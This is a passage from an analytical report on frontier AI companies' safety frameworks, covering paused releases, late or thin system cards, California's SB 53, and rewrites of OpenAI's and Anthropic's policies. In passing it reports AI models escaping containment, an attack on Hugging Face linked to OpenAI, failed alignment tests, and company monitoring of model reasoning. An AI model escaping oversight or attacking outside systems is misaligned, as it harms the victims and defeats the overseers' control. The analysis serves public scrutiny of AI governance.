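| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | About two months after the announcement | Judgement about hacking ability | No, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Start of training for the next model | At least six weeks | Judgement about security and pace | No |
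| Meta's Muse model | A launch | Unclear | Judgement, possibly after an incident | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 | All customer access | 19 days | Government directive | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Some early access | Unclear | Reported government request | Safeguards yes, a limited launch no |
| Anthropic's August pause | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Incidents | No sign that it did |
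| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Incident | Possibly, if the model was Critical |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Indefinitely | Failed alignment test | Possibly, if the model was Critical |

None of these eight decisions is a clear case of a company stopping because a model had crossed a threshold. The text of a company's framework may have called for the decision in only two cases, both at OpenAI, whose framework has a cyber threshold that imposes duties during development.

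On one reading, these decisions are evidence against the charge of checkbox compliance. A company that cared only about meeting its framework's requirements would have sold Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic's own assessment under the RSP permitted it. Anthropic gave up revenue and part of its lead even though it had concluded that the risks the RSP covers were low. OpenAI also shelved a finished model, and before restarting work it had AI agents attack its own research systems, which it was not required to do.

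On the other reading, the same facts show that the frameworks mattered little. If executives hold back a model that their framework would let them sell, the framework sets a lower standard than their own judgement, and the public is depending on that judgement. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI limited their most advanced cyber functions to vetted users. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold and Anthropic's did not, which suggests that both companies were responding to the danger itself.

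The two readings are compatible, because a company can take a danger seriously while its framework does little. Anthropic's decision on Mythos is good evidence that it took the danger seriously but, by the company's own account, no evidence that the RSP binds. The second reading matters more to anyone who has to rely on these companies, because a company's judgement can change when a chief executive leaves or a competitor catches up, and outsiders have no text to check it against. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without publishing a standard that its cyber safeguards had to meet before general release, and the January date for pretraining depends on whether the company is satisfied.

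Competition makes this dependence riskier. OpenAI complained in November that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and it proposed shared thresholds so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November, and Scripps News describes continuing pressure on it to balance its safety values against Wall Street's expectations.

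### How a framework might matter indirectly

A framework could still have contributed to these decisions without requiring any of them. To apply its rules, a company has to hire people who look for dangerous capabilities, give them early access to models and make executives read the results. This process can also reveal dangers that the framework does not list.

Mythos Preview fits this account fairly well. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had tested Claude Opus 4 against the RSP's weapons threshold a year earlier, also produced cyber results for the Mythos system card. When the new model turned out to be unusually good at hacking, Anthropic already had outside testers, including government bodies, and an executive responsible for assessing risk.

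Review before deployment also seems to have spread from public releases to internal use. In early 2026, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to a model, Mythos Preview, to assess whether it might damage the company's internal systems. By November, Anthropic was postponing the full internal deployment of another model for extra testing. It had also announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research on making future models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

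OpenAI's Critical threshold may have helped it contain an incident by prompting more monitoring. California's complaint alleges that the company learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only when the victim reported it. OpenAI then greatly expanded its monitoring, partly because Astra might meet the Critical threshold. In September, it contained an escape by its research model, a different model from Astra, although the two escapes also differed in scale and difficulty.

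Publishing safety reports can itself have an effect by exposing a company's mistakes. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and trusting too much in its own ability to monitor the model's reasoning. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values risk reports for revealing things that are embarrassing or alarming for the companies that publish them. But he thinks a company could game such a report without much difficulty, so the benefit depends on the writers' good faith.

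Amodei (2026) believes that good practices also spread through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in those practices. Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead other employers about what matters to applicants. Spreading practices this way rewards the ones applicants can see, and a published framework is easier for them to see than an internal test.

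A serious weakness of the indirect argument is that supporters can credit a framework with any careful act by a company that has one, so no decision could count against it. Anthropic's founders would probably have employed people to test for these risks without a framework, and a company that sells coding models has commercial reasons to find out how well they can hack. To be convincing, the argument needs a specific link, such as a test that a company ran because its framework required it and that uncovered the danger. That link is missing for Mythos Preview because the RSP had no cyber threshold for the decisive tests to inform.

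In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to learn from its faults. He expects early frameworks to be vague and poorly justified, and suggests that critics should judge these frameworks by how often companies revise them and whether they eventually resolve the open questions. On this view, a framework that does not constrain a company's decisions in 2026 may be a step towards one that does.

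By that test, Anthropic's record on cyberattacks is poor. The Mythos decision exposed an obvious gap in the RSP, but Anthropic's revision of the policy three months later still set no threshold for cyberattacks. If the company built another model with a similar jump in hacking ability, the RSP would again leave the release decision to its executives.

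## Late, missing and incomplete system cards

When a release depends on executives' judgement, outsiders look mainly to the system card for the reasons. Publishing a card is a small burden compared with delaying a launch or building a new filter, so a company that takes its framework seriously should be able to publish one on time without much trouble. Yet OpenAI, Google and xAI have released prominent models with a late card or with no card of their own.

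These cases are exceptions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies now commonly publish the results of pre-deployment tests in a card. But journalists and watchdogs write about missing cards and not about those published on time, so the known cases can't be used to estimate how often cards are late, missing or incomplete.

### The known cases

| Model | Released | First card | Lag | Company's explanation |
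|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | Weeks after release | Weeks | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | It was an "experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 17 July | Unclear | xAI did not answer questions |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | No card | None specific to this model |
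| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No card | None specific to this model |

The later disputes over GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview concerned other documents, since both models had system cards.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google put Gemini 2.5 Pro online on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free. It labelled the model "Experimental" but advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

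Google had promised three times to report on the safety of its models. In 2023 it made a commitment to the White House that covered models ahead of the frontier, which by Google's own description included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later that year it signed up to a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty, and in Seoul in 2024 it agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models.

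Google gave two explanations for the missing card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release experimental. The first explanation suggests that Google accepted it owed a report, while the second suggests it thought the report was not yet due.

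Fortune also asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given earlier versions of Gemini to the British institute.

On 16 April Google released a "Preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model, and published a six-page card. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google promised a more detailed report with the final version and said it would publish such reports "once per model family".

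Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He said it lacked key results, such as those of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. The card also didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them. The fuller report came out on 27 June, 94 days after the launch.

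At the end of August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, which campaigns against rapid AI development, published the letter. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and, for every release, name the outside testers and give the dates of their work.

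Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers carry out safety checks on its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The reply came five months after the launch and answered part of what Fortune had asked in April.

The lawmakers had a good case, though not on every point. A company can assess a model in March and publish the assessment in April without breaking the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, though PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of that promise. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because Google had promised to explain their role and declined when asked.

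People use a safety report to decide whether and how to use a model, so a report that arrives three weeks late can't help with decisions they have already made. Google's best defence is that neither the White House promise nor the Seoul promise set a deadline for publication. Even if that reading of the promises is correct, it is a weak defence of publishing late.

### The exemptions companies claimed

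An "experimental" label is reasonable when a company wants a few outsiders to try an unfinished model before it writes a final account of it. But an attacker can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and Google had opened this one to everybody. Basing the exemption on how many people have access would make more sense than basing it on what the company calls the release.

OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the text of OpenAI's promises fairly well, since the White House commitment and OpenAI's April 2025 announcement both applied to frontier models. OpenAI had also placed o3 below the High threshold, so a model that o3 beats was probably below it too.

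However, "many benchmarks" does not mean all benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risk, but below the level that would block a release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. A one-page comparison of GPT-4.1 and o3 on the dangerous-capability tests would have been enough to support OpenAI's reasoning.

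Google and OpenAI have also released more capable versions of a product without a separate card, arguing that the underlying model had not changed. This exemption is the hardest to judge because outsiders usually can't see which model a product runs on.

Google announced a "major upgrade" to its Deep Think reasoning mode on 12 February 2026, in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run more tests and found the model safe to launch.

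A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) supports this by describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark scores also support it. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model scores 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in its ordinary thinking mode, so most of the improvement over Gemini 3 Pro didn't depend on Deep Think.

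The spokesperson's answer may still have been loosely true, because Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But almost every new model builds on an earlier one, so an exemption that broad would cover most releases. The previous August, Google had also published a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, even though it too was a reasoning mode of an existing model.

The seven-day gap probably did little harm. In the new card, Google reported a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model gave accurate and usable information about weapons, but its instructions for critical stages were not complete or detailed enough to reach the threshold. Its average score on AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human baseline, still below the alert threshold. In cybersecurity it reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the full Critical Capability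 Level.

OpenAI's Pro versions present a similar problem. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"), a 2026 forum post, objected that OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. One of its two authors had discovered the problem after running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake. They noticed that it did markedly better than the ordinary version, then found no published safety results to compare this with.

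The post was later corrected after other readers pointed out that Pro is probably the ordinary model with extra software that produces several answers and selects the best. On this view, a proper safety test of the ordinary model should already cover Pro, because anyone can ask that model the same question many times. OpenAI has released Pro versions without separate cards since at least o3-pro.

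Whether it does depends on how the company scores its tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If a system makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer, its chance of success is:

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

A test that reports the average success rate across attempts would give 20% and badly understate the risk from the Pro version. Counting any success in many attempts would avoid this problem, and OpenAI scored its simulated network attacks for GPT-5.3-Codex that way, giving the model 16 tries at each scenario.

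OpenAI has accepted that the difference between a Pro version and the main version can matter. It explained in the GPT-5 card that it had tested the Pro version on biology because the main version was near the High threshold and parallel attempts could raise the score. That is a sensible rule, and OpenAI could apply it to every Pro release and publish the result in a paragraph of the ordinary card.

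### What a missing card shows

People draw at least four conclusions from a missing card, and they need different evidence.

| Conclusion | Support from a missing card | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not run the tests | Weak | Dated test records, or a statement from staff or outside testers |
| The company ran the tests but did not publish them | Weak | Results published later, with dates before the release |
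| The company did not apply its framework | Weak | A record of who reviewed the model, and when |
| The company broke a promise to publish | Strong, if the promise covered that model by that date | The wording of the promise |

Bankston suggested two explanations for the thin Gemini 2.5 Pro card: Google had not finished its tests, or it had finished them but had a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users. A missing card is slightly better evidence for the first, because a company with no results has nothing to publish. A reader might think there is a 10% chance that a company skipped its tests, and expect a missing card in 90% of cases where the company skipped them and 30% of cases where it ran them. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a missing card would raise the probability of skipped tests from 10% to 25%, and it would still be more likely that the company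 had tested the model.

The companies' later statements mostly support the second explanation. Google told Fortune in April 2025 that it had completed tests before the launch, and in August that the British institute had tested the model, though it gave no dates. OpenAI gave Transformer some information about its tests of deep research before it published the card. Neither company had much reason to admit to skipping tests, so these statements deserve only moderate weight.

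There is less evidence about Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said, without giving results, that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Meanwhile, users had discovered that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. A system card might have warned them if xAI's tests had picked up the behaviour.

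A company can run every test without applying its framework, if the team shares the results with nobody or leadership approves the launch before they arrive. xAI barely had a framework to apply to Grok 4. Gallagher reports that its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and that the company published a fuller version only in August, after Grok 4 had come out. The evidence suggests that Google did apply its framework to the Deep Think update, because it published a full framework evaluation a week later, but the card doesn't show whether Google finished that evaluation before 12 February.

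A missing system card fairly directly shows only that a company broke a promise, and even that depends on the promise's exemptions. Google's White House promise covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI had a plausible argument that its promises did not cover GPT-4.1. xAI never signed the White House commitments, but at the Seoul summit it agreed to report its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments.

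As a partial remedy, the forum post proposes that a team of one to three people keep a set of standard tests ready and run them on any major model released without a substantive card. This would give outsiders some evidence within days. But the team would have to test the public version, with its filters on, so a refusal could hide a dangerous ability. The results would also come too late to influence the release.

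### Punctual cards with little in them

A system card that is published on launch day but doesn't usefully explain the deployment decision is a better sign of checkbox compliance than a missing card, which is non-compliance.

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised both. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives specific results for each kind of severe risk, but ten of its sections, including those on known limitations and on risks and mitigations, only refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Two footnotes to a table comparing the new model with Gemini 3 Pro mention older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were evidently copied from earlier cards.

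A system card's length is a poor guide to its usefulness. A short card can refer to an earlier one to avoid repetition if nothing has changed, and a long card can make the one important result hard to find. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, with the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards in a note near the end. A card can still expose a company's reasoning to criticism, even when the company would prefer a different reading. Without that note, the Midas Project would have had far less evidence for its criticism.

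### Whether readers can trace a result to a decision

OpenAI has promised in its framework to publish its reasons for deploying a model and any other context "that was decisive in the decision to deploy", as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. A reader should therefore be able to follow the reasoning from a test result to the release.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for checking whether system cards report chemical and biological tests in enough detail. The criteria draw on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most concern the test itself: what threat it represents, how the company graded it, which version of the model the company tested, how hard the company tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how well human experts do on the same test.

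The last criteria concern the deployment decision. A report should connect its conclusions to the evidence, state what evidence would have changed them, predict how the next models will perform, and describe any notable disagreement about the results. It should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, because a company that receives them the night before a launch has little chance to act on them.

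STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a company could score well by perfectly describing a useless test. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. They scored each test in each report separately and counted a criterion as met if the report satisfied it at least partly.

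The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its best. The companies had different strengths, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. Reed and colleagues found that combining the best example of each practice from any of the reports would put 16 of 23 criteria within reach.

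Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer instead of identifying every correct answer. When the test's makers later ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not how close the model was to an expert. Reed and colleagues compared its results with published human scores. The model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison overstates the model's performance relative to experts, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

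No report met the other seven criteria. The most important one here is that a report should state what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI sets indicative scores internally but did not publish them. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but no rule for combining the results. The lack of a rule helps explain why Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 for ASL-2 was hard to follow from the card.

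Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that companies publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, which they could later revise. This seems a reasonable compromise, because companies would still use their own judgement but would have to explain any departure from the list.

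The study covers only three reports, and its scoring involved judgement, although two analysts independently scored most of the tests and the companies had a chance to object. It also leaves out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. This omission matters for Opus 4, because much of the argument relied on such work. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

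*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a broader survey, found a similar pattern in the subjects covered by 100 model cards. Technical subjects appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than half. Its separate review of leading companies' documents found the most extensive safety sections in OpenAI's card for GPT-5. This method counts a careful section and an empty one alike, so it probably overstates how much the cards explain.

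*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall alone doesn't prove that any company became more secretive, because an average can also drop when an index adds less open companies or changes its questions. It also reports that companies tend to publish the results of risk evaluations but are less open about their methods, the role of third parties, and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

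The index also offers a possible explanation for thin cards. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored, all major developers, ranked in the middle. The index suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. If so, a company will publish only enough to escape criticism, which is close to what critics mean by checkbox compliance.

Studies from 2026 suggest that the central gap persists. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, lists the types of safety claim that companies make, what readers would need to check each one, and what companies typically leave out. One such claim is that a company's tests were sufficient to support a release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's transparency,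 but concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. If a framework doesn't specify what a result should lead to, a system card can't trace that result to a decision.

Companies already have some of the explanation they haven't published. OpenAI's framework requires staff to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI could publish an edited version of that summary without writing anything new.

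### The transparency report under SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made much of this a legal duty, with the penalties described earlier. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The duty applies to new models and to "substantially modified" versions of existing ones, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

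The basic report covers simple matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say whether third-party evaluators took part, and describe the steps they took to follow their framework. The last two requirements are directly relevant to the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, in which Google declined for months to discuss outside testers.

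The law narrows two of the three exemptions. A developer can no longer publish a report weeks after deployment, so to justify a delay it would have to argue that a free public experiment was not a deployment. Having a stronger model also no longer exempts a developer from reporting on a weaker one. According to METR's (2026) summary of the law, coverage depends on whether training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not have mattered that GPT-4.1 trailed o3 on benchmarks. Outsiders would still have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.1 to tell whether the law covered it.

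Under the law, companies have the most room to defend the exemption for the same underlying model, since they can argue that using more computing power per answer doesn't "substantially" modify a model. The table's two cases from after the law took effect, the Deep Think update and GPT-5.4 Pro, both raise this issue. Two cases can't establish a trend, and OpenAI had released Pro versions without separate cards before the law existed.

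SB 53 has probably changed the legal status of system cards more than their contents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer that already discloses the required information in a system card complies without writing anything else. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. Better reporting also began before the law took effect. Google DeepMind published its separate framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The governor had signed SB 53 that September, so Google may have been preparing for the law or responding to the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

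The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more in the long run. It gives claims in system cards legal weight, so companies have a reason to check them before publishing. As with frameworks, companies may also have a reason to promise less and write less precisely.

Some of the most useful information is not public. Large developers must summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but these summaries go to a California state agency. The public report also doesn't have to state which test results would have stopped a release. A company could therefore publish an accurate report on time and comply with the law without readers being able to tell whether the tests affected its decision. Adding the indicative list of such results that Reed and colleagues recommend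 would give readers much of the missing information, with little extra work for companies that already set these scores internally.

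## When companies rewrite their own thresholds and commitments

A company that finds its safety framework inconvenient can obey it, break it or rewrite it, and it needs no outsider's permission to rewrite it. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A safety framework may constrain a company even if the company can rewrite it, because staff have to draft and argue over the new text, critics notice, and employees who joined because of the old promise may object. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rewrite costs the equivalent of $50 million in staff time and lost trust. The company would build a $20 million filter to comply at its next launch, but it would rewrite the rule if the launch after that required a pause costing $500 million. Smaller costs can also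 add up to a rewrite. If the company expected to spend $20 million at each of three launches, it would save $10 million by rewriting at the start.

The time it takes to change a framework also matters. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, began pushing for the rewrite a year before it took effect, according to Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A change that takes a year can't be finished in time for a launch a few weeks away. Small edits are much faster. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard about a week before launching Claude Opus 4. A company is therefore most likely to follow its framework when doing so suddenly becomes a moderate burden, and least likely when it can see a very large burden coming.

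### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The first Preparedness Framework had two levels below High, called low and medium. OpenAI removed both in version 2, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Removing them probably didn't weaken public protection much, but readers lost an official sign that a model was moving towards High.

OpenAI also changed which dangers could trigger a threshold. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion failed this test, so OpenAI moved it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. Long-range autonomy, which had been part of a broader tracked category, also became a research category.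 Ten months later, when OpenAI had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, the company had no robust test for it.

The most important addition was a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first meet these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
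- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a filter prevents little harm if the people it turns away can get the same help elsewhere. That is true for any one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 40%, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to just above 40%. The second condition might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

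Of the four conditions, public acknowledgement helps outsiders most, but OpenAI made no such acknowledgement for any of the launches described earlier. Competitors can also influence a launch less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about competitors' safeguards. The group could accept a weaker filter on those grounds without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements, and the four conditions would not apply.

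Anthropic already had a similar clause in a footnote to version 2.2 of the RSP. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The footnote didn't require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, so OpenAI's clause is stricter on paper.

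### The pledge to pause and what replaced it

Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as using a weaker model to answer questions on some subjects. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

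Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general duty to pause.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training | No general duty to pause |
| Less careful competitors | A possible reason to lower safeguards, with public acknowledgement | The reason for separating Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
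| Goals for future safeguards | Standards intended to keep risk acceptable | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic considers achievable |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports with each deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry is widest for the most dangerous capabilities. For AI that could help expert teams develop new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to resist even well-resourced attackers, but it promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share policy proposals with governments.

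Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Neither covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless.

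Claude Mythos Preview shows how narrow the first promise is. Amodei later described a lead of several months in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic had concluded that the model was not capable enough to meet the definition. On 2 April, five days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had revised how it applied that definition. It called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to reflect its original intent.

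Anthropic revised the definition again in July. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old pace. Anthropic decided that this doubling would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture a dramatic acceleration and overall progress is no faster than before. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Neither revision is known to have changed the verdict on a particular model, but each made it harder for outsiders to compare verdicts.

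Some of the later edits made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. It also added that it might consider a pause in situations other than the two it had listed.

The roadmap is supposed to replace some of the pressure the old pledge created. Its goals include keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic describes these as public goals it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments. Karnofsky expects missed goals to lead to embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He thinks the old RSP worked mostly this way too, because everyone knew leadership had publicly endorsed its goals.

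### The pressure to find that a capability was missing

Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy is about its highest thresholds, which covered state-level weapons programmes and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's leadership thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

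Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky writes that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the justifications for the rewrite and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

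The admission of pressure is credible because it embarrasses the company. Karnofsky's belief that nobody gave in to it deserves less weight, since people under such pressure often don't notice its effect on their own judgment. He also had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because it supported the case for a change he had sought for a year. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that readers were ignoring Karnofsky's financial interest, through marriage, in Anthropic's coming stock market listing.

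If Karnofsky is right, a very strict rule can weaken the evidence it depends on. Staff who know that a positive finding could halt the company may demand stronger proof before making one, without breaking any rule or intending to deceive anyone.

### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, while version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was still in force. A model reached one of the policy's thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. The company had planned to rule this out with an easier test. If a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, it couldn't replace a researcher.

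By 2026 such tests were of little use because Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on one task with an experimental set of supporting tools. The threshold for that task was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate entry-level research jobs. Anthropic then argued from this that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low.

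Asking staff was a sensible thing to do. They use the model for the work in question and can notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, such as poor judgment about which experiment to run next. But 16 is a small number. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, the result would be compatible with about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing, because a random sample would then miss every dissenter about 5% of the time:

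0.83¹⁶ ≈ 5%

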